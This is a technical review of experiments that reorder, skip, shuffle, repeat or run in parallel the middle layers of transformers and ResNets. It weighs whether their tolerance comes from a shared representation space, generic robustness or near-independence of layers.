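# Why transformers tolerate reordered middle layers: a shared representation space or generic robustness

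## The reordering experiments and the two explanations

A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers that share one architecture but differ in their learned weights. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with about 202 million weights each. The layers always run in the same order during training, so each one learns to work on the output of the layer below it. Changing the order of the first few layers or the last one or two tends to break a trained model. But experimenters have swapped the middle layers between them, shuffled them, run them in reverse order and run them side by side, all without retraining, and the models kept much of their performance.

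This tolerance of reordering has two rival explanations. One is that the middle layers share a representation space, so each layer can use any other's output. The other is generic robustness, meaning that trained networks keep working despite many kinds of damage, including a changed layer order.

### Layers, and what experimenters do to them

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on:

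x_next = x + f(x)

f(x) is the layer's contribution, and x_next is the hidden state after that layer. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Inside f, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each token separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

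Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by input weights and "writes" by adding its result back. This description omits normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, also omits it for simplicity. Contributions are easy to confuse with hidden states, each of which is a running sum. Two successive hidden states can therefore be nearly identical even when what the layer between them added is unlike any earlier contribution.

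Suppose four middle layers normally run in the order A, B, C, D. A skip leaves one out, so if B is skipped, C receives A's output. An adjacent swap exchanges two neighbours, giving A, C, B, D. A shuffle puts the layers in random order, and a reversal runs them backwards. In parallel execution, all four receive the input that would normally go to A, and the average of their outputs goes to the rest of the model. Repetition runs a single layer in all four positions. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried all six on language models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes interchange, in which two layers trade positions and both still run once, from replacement, in which a copy of one layer's weights overwrites another layer. An adjacent swap is a mild form of interchange, and repetition is a large-scale form of replacement.

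A two-layer example shows what a swap changes. The intact model computes x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)), and the swapped model computes x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x)). Both functions still run after the swap, but f₂ no longer receives f₁'s contribution, and f₁ receives an input that includes f₂'s contribution, which never happened in training.

Researchers mostly measure the damage with perplexity or KL divergence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. KL divergence compares the intact model's next-token distribution p with the altered model's distribution q by summing p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ, even if their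 predictions are equally accurate.

Ablation removes a component, or one direction in a hidden state, by overwriting it with zeros or with its average value over many inputs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, prefer the average. A zero may be a value that never occurred in training, so it may do harm because the input is unusual, even if no useful information was lost. Skipping a layer amounts to zeroing its whole contribution, so it has the same problem.

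### Deletion and shuffling in image networks

The dispute began with image classifiers. Residual networks, or ResNets, appeared in 2015. As in a transformer layer, a skip connection carries the input past each block unchanged, and the block adds its own result. Skip connections made networks of more than a hundred layers practical to train. Earlier designs such as VGG lack them, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

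Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then deleted its blocks one at a time. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, and only deleting the blocks that reduce the image's resolution had some effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on the larger ImageNet collection behaved much like the smaller ResNet. In a 15-layer VGG network, however, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues had not trained these ResNets with blocks missing, and when they did train one with random blocks left out at each step, its resilience improved only slightly.

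Error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. It was about 6% for the intact network and around 20% with ten of the 54 blocks gone, and performance fell severely with twenty gone. Veit and colleagues also shuffled the network by swapping more and more randomly chosen pairs of blocks. They compared each new order with the trained one using Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, and error again rose smoothly as the order moved away from the trained one. They swapped only blocks with matching dimensions and left the resolution-changing blocks in place.

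Veit and colleagues base their explanation on the paths data can take through the network. Data can pass through each block or around it, so a ResNet with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them, whereas VGG has a single path that any deletion breaks. On this view, a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of models that vote, though Veit and colleagues concede that it is not strictly one. An ensemble gets worse only gradually as it loses members.

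Veit and colleagues add that the paths that matter are short. More than 95% of the paths through 54 blocks pass through between 19 and 35 of them, but almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, just 0.45% of the total. Deleting blocks removes a larger share of the long paths than of the short ones. Removing ten blocks leaves about a third of the five-block paths and roughly one in 2,800 of the 27-block paths, by their formula. They also trained a network that used only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, and it did as well as the full one, with 5.96% error against 6.10%.

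In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) built a 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block. Its error was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of a 110-layer ResNet of the same size. They read this as support for the ensemble view, but the support is fairly weak, because we can learn little about how a trained deep network works from a shallow one that learns the task equally well.

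The path count also has a weakness, which is that the paths are not independent. The second block receives the sum of the input and the first block's contribution. Because the block is nonlinear, its output does not split neatly into one part for each, so removing one path changes what others contribute.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raised a related question that counting paths leaves open: how can a block still do its job when its input has changed? Their answer is that all the blocks between two changes of dimension, a "stage", work on a single representation. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later blocks refine it, so a given unit stands for the same feature throughout the stage. Greff and colleagues call this preserving feature identity and write it as

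E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

where aᵢᵏ is the value of unit i after block k and Aᵢ is the value on which that feature converges. Each block then supplies an unbiased estimate of the same target. After a deletion, the next block receives a noisier estimate in a familiar code. After a shuffle, every block still takes in and puts out the same kind of vector. Greff and colleagues do allow for a limit: a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements, and shuffling would then hurt it.

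Greff and colleagues checked the equation on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage underestimated its targets. The test is lenient because the average error will be near zero whenever contributions average out to zero over the data, and they point out that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step inside the blocks, makes that likely. The spread should also shrink with almost any encoding, because fewer contributions separate a later block from the end of its stage. Their visual example is more persuasive, though anecdotal. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter were three light sources and six glossy highlights in the first block of a stage, but eight of the nine were highlights in a later block, which looks like one feature becoming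 sharper.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, described the ensemble and refinement readings as two schools of thought and suggested that both were partly right. They also expressed refinement mathematically. To a first approximation, a block changes the loss (the error that training minimises) by the dot product of its contribution with the gradient of the loss at that point, so training should favour contributions that point against the gradient. In four kinds of ResNet, they found that every block's contribution did so on average, most strongly in the later blocks. But in two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, with contributions up to twice as long as the incoming vector, and deleting these blocks was catastrophic.

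Belrose and colleagues repeated both measurements on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. Deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, so the tolerance of deletion carries over from image networks to language models. The gradient result carries over too. At every layer, the contribution pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time, though the cosines were small, never above 0.05 in size. This is weaker evidence for a common code than it may seem, because a contribution can lower the loss in whatever code the next layer uses.

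The 2016 experiments do not decide between the two explanations. VGG's collapse is consistent with both, because without skip connections it has neither the surplus of paths nor any pressure to keep a feature in the same place from layer to layer. Shuffling gives blocks inputs that never occurred in training, so it looks like better evidence for Greff and colleagues. But many short paths still have their few blocks in the trained order after a shuffle, and those paths might explain the result.

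### Four meanings of a shared space

In a transformer, the refinement reading becomes the claim that the middle layers share a representation space. A direction in the residual stream would have roughly the same meaning across all middle layers, so each could use another's output without translation. A displaced layer should then still do useful work. The generic robustness explanation is that the model tolerates reordering as it tolerates other damage, regardless of how its layers encode information. The displaced layers might output almost nothing useful, provided the rest of the network can compensate. The ensemble reading is one version of this second explanation.

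Both explanations could be true of the same model. If the layers are nearly independent, meaning that one layer's contribution hardly changes what another computes, their order would be unimportant whether or not they share a representation space.

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "shared space" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that all layers work on vectors with the same number of dimensions. A transformer satisfies this by construction, since a layer cannot add its contribution to a vector of another length. This guarantees only that a reordered model will run. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside the attention step, often handles 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) states that one component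 can influence a later one exactly when the subspace it writes to lines up with the subspace the later one reads. Layers could therefore share the whole vector while some of them communicate through subspaces that the others don't use.

The additive design also does not determine what a direction means. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* describes what happens when an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream at one layer. Later hidden states do not shift by v, or by any simple function of v, because every layer in between responds nonlinearly and changes its own contribution. The coordinate axes are arbitrary in theory, since one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing the model's behavior. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do have special significance, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally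 attributes to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights in training. This finding concerns only the axes and does not show whether layer 10 and layer 20 use a given direction for the same thing.

The shared-space explanation needs a stronger claim, that each direction has the same meaning at different layers. One can test this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect some property from the hidden states at one layer. If the layers share a code, the probe should work unchanged on another layer. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) ran this test with Greek sentences in usual and unusual word orders. Probes from roughly layers 5 to 19 worked above chance on a wide range of other layers, but they did worse on the hidden states of late layers and were close to chance by the end. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 failed on early layers, where it labelled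 99.3% of the unusual sentences as usual. For this one property of sentences, the result is consistent with a common code in the middle layers and a different one later. A probe that works across layers shows that the information is there in the same form, but not that the layers use it.

A weaker claim, though still stronger than equal dimensions, is that directions keep their meaning up to a linear map. Layer 20 might represent everything that layer 10 does, but rotated, stretched or shifted. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues relies on this possibility. For each layer, they train a "translator", a matrix plus a constant vector, that converts the layer's hidden states into the form the final layer uses. They introduced it because they saw representations drift with depth. A good translator is weak evidence about reordering, because experimenters who swap two layers don't insert a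 translator between them. A linear correspondence therefore helps only if the map barely changes the hidden states.

The strongest claim is that the layers compute the same function. Order tolerance does not require this, since layers that share a representation space could each do a different job. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of the models they studied do have different jobs. Garcia warns against inferring that layers compute the same function because their hidden states are similar, since two different functions can agree on typical inputs. Work on ResNets gave an early hint that refinement is not one operation repeated. Greff and colleagues cited work in which blocks within a stage shared weights with little loss of performance, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that simply sharing weights among the later blocks gave bad results. Using separate normalisation for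 each step fixed much of the problem. The shared 110-layer network then reached 6.62% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99% for an ordinary ResNet with about as many weights and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network.

### Three forms of generic robustness

"Robustness" also needs to be broken down, because at least three mechanisms could produce it. One is redundancy, in which several components carry the same information or do the same work, so losing one does little damage even if the rest of the network doesn't react. The ensemble reading is a redundancy account, because it holds that when a block is removed, enough paths remain to produce the same answer without changing.

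Self-repair does require later components to react, by changing what they compute to make up for part of the damage to an earlier one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour between neighbouring layers. In intact models, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the one just before it. When the experimenters doubled the earlier contribution in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they subtracted it instead, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was removed, and this effect was strongest in the earlier layers. It is unclear how a layer could do this, because it receives only the sum of everything written so far and has no obvious way to pick out its neighbour's share.

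Damping is the shrinking of a disturbance, even an arbitrary added vector, as it passes through later layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), experimenters injected a vector into the residual stream. The disturbed hidden states drew closer to the undisturbed ones layer by layer, and the component along the injected direction decayed exponentially. In a reordered model, damping would mean that the errors from misplaced layers fade if enough normal layers follow.

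Self-repair and damping can be hard to tell apart. Skipping a layer removes its contribution, which is the same as adding the negative of that contribution, so a later layer that cancels deviations of any kind will also restore part of what was removed. Damping may not be entirely generic, though. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbed the residual stream at an early layer, by default layer 2, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small disturbances had little effect, but the size of the effect depended on their direction. If the network absorbs errors better in some directions than others, its tolerance of a misplaced layer may depend on the direction of that layer's contribution, and therefore on how the layer represents what it writes.

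## What each explanation predicts

A short calculation gives the approximate cost of swapping two layers. It also shows why near-independence counts as a third explanation of layer-order tolerance.

### The cost of changing the order

If two neighbouring layers with contributions f and g run in that order on an input x, the result is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). If both layers run on x and the model adds up their contributions, the result is x + f(x) + g(x). The difference, g(x + f(x)) − g(x), is the change in g's output caused by f's contribution.

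The Jacobian of g, written J_g, gives an estimate of this amount. It is a matrix of slopes: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of g's contribution changes as coordinate j of the input changes. Multiplying J_g by a small vector gives the approximate change in g's contribution when that vector joins the input. Therefore

(f then g) − (both on x) ≈ J_g f

By the same reasoning, running g first differs from running both on x by about J_f g. Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of a swap:

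(f then g) − (g then f) ≈ J_g f − J_f g

J_g f and J_f g are the cross-terms of the pair. In a transformer, x stands for the vectors of all tokens together, because attention lets a change in one token's vector alter what a layer adds to another's.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, proved both formulas for smooth functions. If both functions shrink to half their size, the cross-terms shrink to a quarter and the error of the approximation to about an eighth. They also tested the idea on the attention and feed-forward steps within single layers. They scored each layer by how much its feed-forward contribution changed when they removed the attention contribution from its input, then ran the two steps on the same input in selected layers. In GPT-2-large, doing this in 18 low-scoring layers raised the loss by 0.02, while doing it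 in four high-scoring layers raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, the loss rose by 0.009 with eight low-scoring layers and by 0.71 with four high-scoring ones. The size of the cross-term therefore predicts the damage, at least between the two steps within a layer.

The approximation treats g as linear over the distance that f moves the input. It fails when f's contribution is large, as in the first few blocks of some ResNets. It can also fail when the contribution is small, because attention may switch from one token to another after a slight shift, and some activation functions have a kink where no single slope applies.

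Normalisation shrinks the change that reordering makes to a layer's input. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, gives the derivative of RMSNorm, the rescaling step in many current models. A change at right angles to the residual stream shrinks in proportion to the stream's length, and a change along the stream almost vanishes. The effect of a layer's contribution therefore depends on its length relative to the stream's. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that in Llama 3.1 70B this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. That alone should make order less important in the second half, whatever representation the layers use.

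With more than two layers, each pair whose order changes adds its own difference, to the same approximation. An adjacent swap reverses one pair. Swapping two layers d positions apart reverses 2d − 1 pairs, because each also changes order with every layer in between. Reversing 20 layers reverses 190 pairs. The same count applies when layers run in parallel. Running ten layers side by side removes 45 cross-terms, while running them as five parallel pairs, one pair after another, removes only five.

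### A worked example

Let x = (1, 0, 0). Layer f adds 0.1 times coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, and layer g adds coordinate 2 to coordinate 3. With f first, x becomes (1, 0.1, 0) and then (1, 0.1, 0.1). With g first, coordinate 2 is still zero when g runs, so g adds nothing and the result is (1, 0.1, 0). The results differ by (0, 0, 0.1), which matches the formula. J_g has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in row 3 and column 2, so J_g f is (0, 0, 0.1), and J_f g is zero. The match is exact because both layers are linear.

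If g instead adds 0.1 times coordinate 1 to coordinate 3, both orders give (1, 0.1, 0.1). Running both layers on the same input gives the same result.

In the first version, f and g share a code in the strict sense that f writes a value into coordinate 2 and g uses it without translation, so swapping them breaks the computation. The second pair tolerates any order because neither layer uses what the other writes. Layers that communicate through a shared code are therefore generally sensitive to order, and perfect order tolerance can be a sign that layers do not communicate.

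The refinement reading of ResNets depends on an exception to this. Garcia points out that J_g f − J_f g can be small because the slopes are small, because the two layers compute nearly the same function, or because the cross-terms match even though the functions differ. As an example of the last case, suppose that a number starts at 0 and should reach 1, that f closes 40% of the remaining gap, and that g closes 20%. Applied in sequence, the layers give 0.52 in either order, although each layer's contribution depends on how far the other has already moved the estimate. Applied in parallel to the same input, they give 0.6, because neither contribution allows for the other. Both cross-terms are −0.08, so they cancel when the layers are swapped but not when they run in parallel.

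Running layers in parallel is a stricter test than swapping them of whether they depend on each other's output. If a model tolerated swaps much better than parallel runs, some of its layers would probably use each other's output in a way that does not depend on order. This comparison requires summing the layers' contributions. Sun and colleagues averaged the outputs, which also divides each contribution by the number of parallel layers, so their parallel runs combine the damage from smaller contributions with the damage from layers not receiving each other's output.

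### Near-independence as a third explanation

Near-independence means that both cross-terms are small. The middle layers then don't need to communicate in a shared code, because each depends little on the others' outputs, and reordering them causes little error to repair. They still have to read what the early layers wrote, just as both layers in the second version of the example read coordinate 1.

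Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, explicitly propose that layers are nearly independent. They write out the computation of two successive layers, mark the terms through which the first affects the second, and hypothesise that these terms have minimal impact. They began from the observation that Llama 2 7B tolerated shuffling, which they read as "multiple layers working at the same level of abstraction". That observation supports the hypothesis only weakly, because large terms could have cancelled. Their later experiments, which ran layers in parallel, are better support because they removed these terms.

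Csordás and colleagues measured the dependence more directly. They subtracted one layer's contribution from a later layer's input, without letting the change pass through the layers in between, and recorded how much the later layer's contribution changed. This is J_g f measured with a full-sized step. In a second version, they skipped the layer and let the change pass through the layers in between. On ten school maths problems, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers computed, yet the second-half layers were about as important for the model's predictions as earlier ones. They conclude that these layers' computations are important but mostly independent of one another.

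Ten problems is a small sample, but each value is the largest effect over all tokens and problems, which makes the low values more convincing. Layers in the first half of the model had much stronger effects on later layers. The direct measurements also showed strong links between isolated pairs of layers, some of them far apart. Near-independence is therefore more plausible for the later middle layers than for the earlier ones, though there may be exceptions even among the later ones.

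Independent layers need not be redundant. Two layers could do separate, essential jobs, in which case swapping them would do little harm but skipping either would do a lot. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that layers are also redundant. On this account, most layers do similar work, the model averages out their errors, and the part of the loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Skipping one of many such layers should then do little harm too.

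Similarity between hidden states cannot distinguish the two explanations. In the protein models that *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examines, skipping a layer barely affects later layers in the same regions where hidden states are most similar from layer to layer. A layer that adds little to the residual stream will produce both results, whether or not the layers share a representation space.

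### Why skip connections favour fixed directions

One argument for the shared-space explanation comes from architecture. In a network without skip connections, relabelling the units of any layer doesn't change the function the network computes, provided the next layer's weights are adjusted to match, so unit 7 in one layer need not correspond to unit 7 in the next. An identity skip connection prevents layers from being relabelled independently, because it adds the old vector to the new one coordinate by coordinate. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) matched the units of separately trained ResNets and had to use a single relabelling for layers joined by skip connections.

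This shows only that the layers must use the same coordinates. There is also pressure to keep the same code, because changing it requires a layer to write more. Information that an early layer writes in some direction stays there until another layer cancels it. To turn a vector of length r through an angle θ without changing its length, a layer must add a vector of length 2r sin(θ/2). For a right angle that is about 1.41r, which is longer than the original vector. Leaving the information in place requires no further writing, and every later layer can find it in the same direction.

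The pressure is weaker over many layers. Ten layers could each turn the vector by 9 degrees with an update of length only 0.16r, leaving it at right angles to its original direction. Neighbouring layers would then have almost the same code, while distant layers would have unrelated ones.

Some evidence suggests that directions do persist. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into a small number of active features, on the hidden states of all layers together. Many features were active at several layers. But the skip connection carries vectors forward, so a feature could stay active even if no later layer used it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) is more informative about the layers themselves. The weights of trained residual blocks aligned with the identity map, which suggests that blocks tend to write along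 the directions they read. This alignment required the skip connection. The paper proposes that correlated weight updates within a block cause the alignment, which is plausible but unproven.

Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, tested how skip connections affect order tolerance. BERT, an early transformer, failed to train without them, so the researchers used small image networks trained on handwritten digits. Swapping adjacent layers in a plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, even with layer normalisation. With skip connections, the same swaps caused almost no loss. This is good evidence that skip connections produce the tolerance. Like VGG's collapse, it does not show whether they do so through a shared representation space, because skip connections also let each layer make a small change instead of replacing the whole vector.

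Fixed directions can also be a handicap. Greff and colleagues compared ways of transforming word representations in a small language model. A purely additive skip connection gave a perplexity of 91.3, only slightly better than a plain layer's 92.6. Versions with a learned gate that could shrink the old value reached about 79. They concluded that some tasks require replacing features, which gates make easier. A transformer has no such gate on its residual stream, so a layer can erase a feature only by adding its negative.

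### Tests that could separate the explanations

The table gives each explanation's prediction for five comparisons. The mechanisms behind generic robustness do not always predict the same thing.

| Test | Shared representation space | Generic robustness | Near-independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering layers against skipping them | Reordering costs less, because displaced layers still do useful work | Reordering costs about as much as skipping, or more | Reordering costs little; skipping costs whatever the layers' work is worth |
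| Reordering against a random perturbation of equal size | Reordering does less harm if its errors resemble rough estimates in the usual code | Similar harm for similar size | No firm prediction; the reordering error should be small |
| Identity connection against a fitted map | The identity works almost as well | The fitted map may work much better | The identity preserves what early layers wrote; no prediction for what middle layers write |
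| Near against distant pairs | Cost rises with the number of reversed pairs, then jumps where the code changes | Cost follows the size of the disturbance and the number of normal layers left to absorb it | Cost follows the measured cross-terms, whatever the distance |
| Downstream compensation present or blocked | Little difference | Blocking makes damage worse under self-repair or damping, but not under redundancy | Little difference |

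Comparing reordering with skipping can provide evidence against generic robustness, but it does not separate the other two explanations, because both predict that reordering layers hurts performance less than skipping them. To tell those two apart, experimenters need to measure the cross-terms, as Csordás and colleagues did, or compare swapping layers with running them in parallel.

An identity connection passes one layer's output to another layer unchanged, while a fitted map first applies a small trained transformation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses identity connections between pairs of separate networks and calls the loss in performance the identity stitching penalty. Within a single transformer, connecting layer 10 directly to layer 15 skips layers 11 to 14, so a fitted map can perform better than an identity connection by approximating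 the average effect of the skipped layers, even if layers 10 and 15 represent information in the same way.

Swapping layers ten positions apart reverses the order of 19 pairs of layers, so it should usually do more harm than an adjacent swap, even if all the layers share one code. Zhao and colleagues found that distant swaps in BERT were generally worse, but all three explanations predict this. A sudden jump in harm would be more informative. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports one in Qwen3-8B, where skipping or repeating a block of layers destroyed accuracy if the block included layers from both sides of layer 6. The predictions decoded from intermediate layers also changed sharply there. This fits a change of code at layer 6, although disturbing early layers is harmful for other reasons too.

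Blocking compensation means holding later layers' contributions at their values in the intact model. If reordering leaves an error e in the stream, the next layer normally turns it into e + g(x + e) − g(x), where x is the intact stream and g is the layer's contribution. The skip connection carries e forward unchanged, and the layer's response may shrink or amplify it. *FeatCal* (2026) separates the same two parts in its study of errors in merged models. Holding the contributions fixed leaves only e. This control is imperfect because the fixed contributions come from the intact run and may supply the correct answer by themselves.

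No published study of layer order appears to include the equal-size control. The closest experiment tests a different kind of damage. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) takes the difference between two numerical variants of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and adds it to the residual stream in the first block. This raised the loss to 1.25, while five random perturbations of the same length at every token left it at about 0.50. Perturbations of equal size therefore did different amounts of harm, which counts against the simplest form of generic robustness. The result also reveals a weakness in the control. A random vector may lie mostly in directions that no layer uses, so the layers could still share a code even if reordering did more harm than random noise of equal size.

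An untrained network would be another baseline, because any order tolerance it had could not come from a learned representation space. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, propose measuring the difference between two orders of operation and including untrained networks as a comparison, but report no results. For trained models, a fairer version of the equal-size control would record the error that reordering causes on one text and add it to the hidden states of another. This perturbation would have a realistic size and direction, but its content would not match the second text.

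## Running middle layers out of order or in parallel

The broadest reordering experiments on language models come from Sun and colleagues, who compare layers to a line of painters, each adding strokes to a canvas and passing it on. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B and with BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million weights. They also ran some of the tests on Llama2-13B, Llama2-70B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

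### Ranking the changes by harm

In most of the tests, Sun and colleagues kept the outer layers in place and changed all the layers between them, starting with a few at the centre and widening the stretch until it covered almost the whole model. They scored Llama2 on five benchmarks: science exam questions (ARC), commonsense (HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), maths word problems (GSM8K) and word prediction (LAMBADA). They rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's performance, then took the median of the five.

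Repeating the centre layer did the most harm and soon reduced Llama2-7B to chance-level performance. Next, in decreasing order of harm, were skipping the layers, running them in parallel, reversing them and shuffling them, with each shuffling score averaged over ten random orders. Looped parallel execution, which feeds the average output of the parallel layers back into the same layers for a total of three rounds, did the least harm. Reversal may be worse than shuffling because it puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a random shuffle reverses only half of them on average, or 95 of the 190 pairs in a set of 20 layers.

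When the layers ran in parallel, scores on GSM8K collapsed while scores on the other four benchmarks declined gradually. The median barely reflects this collapse because one very low score out of five hardly moves it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the altered model had to add up the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the sums correctly but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142. They conclude that reasoning depends more on layer order than commonsense does, perhaps because some step-by-step work happens within a single pass through the layers.

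GSM8K also requires much longer answers than the other benchmarks, so small errors have more chances to ruin them. A model that got each token right 98% of the time would finish a 100-token solution without an error only about 13% of the time. But answer length can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell steeply under most of the changes on ARC, which only requires choosing among given answers.

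All three sizes of Llama2 declined in much the same way as a growing share of their layers was removed, and Mistral-7B closely followed Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less tolerant, especially of changes in order. The BERT scores are harder to interpret because the standard procedure fine-tunes BERT on each task before scoring it, which gives the altered model a chance to adapt. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the BERT tests with the model frozen, training only a new output layer. With or without fine-tuning, looped parallel execution sometimes beat the intact BERT, so small differences between these scores probably mean little.

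### What averaging does to parallel layers

Parallel execution ranks below reversal, which seems to suggest that the layers need each other's output, even in the wrong order. But Sun and colleagues averaged the parallel outputs, so the stream after M layers is

x + (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M

As M grows, the result approaches that of a single typical layer, which isn't far from skipping the whole stretch.

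Looping partly undoes this. If the contributions hardly change from one round to the next, K rounds add K/M of the full sum, so M rounds restore all of it. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when they ran nearly the whole model in parallel. We would expect this pattern if a single round works poorly mainly because the contributions are too small.

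"Transformer Layers as Painters" gives a different reason for looping. A layer might add something useful only after other layers have written what it needs, just as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of a car. More rounds would then let information pass between layers. The best number of rounds could also grow with M for this reason, so the looping results don't separate the two explanations. Adding up the layers' contributions in a single round, without dividing by M, would separate them.

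Calvo González and colleagues ran many consecutive pairs of layers in parallel, which drops only the cross-terms, and perplexity rose only slightly. Groups of three did less well. Near-independence between layers would predict this, because running twelve layers as six pairs removes six cross-terms, while running them as four groups of three removes twelve. The team also found that shuffling nearby layers did less harm than shuffling distant ones.

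*CQIL* (2024), a study of how to speed up language models, found that the inputs of successive layers become more similar with depth. This fits the relatively small contributions that Csordás and colleagues measured in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Because similar inputs don't guarantee similar outputs, the researchers also gave layers the inputs of earlier layers and used how much this damaged the model to choose which layers to run in parallel.

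### Why repetition fails

Performance collapses when the middle layers are replaced with copies of the centre layer, so they can't all compute the same function. This rules out the strongest version of the shared-space claim, in which the layers share a function as well as a representation space. Garcia found a similar pattern for single pairs of layers, where swapping two layers never did more harm than overwriting one with the other.

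Repeating a middle layer is worse than leaving the layers out, but the reason is less obvious. Sun and colleagues compared a version of Llama2-7B that skipped five middle layers with one that repeated the centre layer in their place. In the skipped version, the similarities between hidden states followed the same trend as in the intact model. In the repeated version, the hidden states drifted apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that repeating a layer pushes the hidden states out of the shared representation space.

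The drift can be explained without a shared space. Suppose nine layers each add a vector of length 1. The stream moves a distance of 3 if the vectors are at right angles to one another, but about 9 if the same layer runs nine times and adds nearly the same vector each time. Later layers would then receive an input far outside their training range, whatever representation the layers use.

If a layer refined an estimate by closing 40% of the remaining gap to a target on each pass, nine passes would close 99% of the gap and further passes would add almost nothing. Judging by the repetition results, the centre layer of Llama2-7B doesn't work this way, at least not for everything it writes. Layers could still refine a shared estimate together, with each one correcting a different part of it.

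### Does tolerance imply a shared space?

Sun and colleagues infer that middle layers share a representation space partly from how well Llama2-7B tolerates skipping one middle layer or swapping two adjacent ones. Belrose and colleagues reason similarly from the finding that Pythia 6.9B tolerated the deletion of any layer except the first. They describe the same tolerance in ResNets as strong support for the view that adjacent layers encode similar representations.

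Tolerance of deletion is weak evidence for that idea, because redundancy predicts it just as well. Sun and colleagues have a better argument in the fact that reordering does less harm than skipping. Let c be the contribution that a layer makes in the intact model and c′ the one it makes in the wrong place. Skipping the layer leaves an error of −c in the stream, and moving it leaves an error of c′ − c. The second error is shorter when

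c · c′ > |c′|² / 2

If c and c′ have the same length, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. A misplaced layer that wrote an unrelated vector of the same length would leave an error about 1.41 times as long as the error from skipping it. If the network tolerated damage of any kind, we would therefore expect reordering to be worse than skipping. Since reordering is better, misplaced layers probably still compute something useful.

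This argument depends on errors of equal length being equally harmful, which is only roughly true. It also leaves open another explanation, which neither Sun and colleagues nor later experimenters seem to have ruled out. Part of a layer's contribution may be nearly the same for every input, and later layers may depend on it. Skipping a layer removes this constant part, while moving the layer largely keeps it. Reordering could then do less damage than skipping even if the misplaced layers responded to nothing useful in the text. Experimenters could check this by replacing each layer's contribution with its average over many texts and comparing the damage with that from reordering.

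Even without this gap, the argument would not establish a shared space, because near-independence also predicts the same ranking by making c′ almost equal to c.

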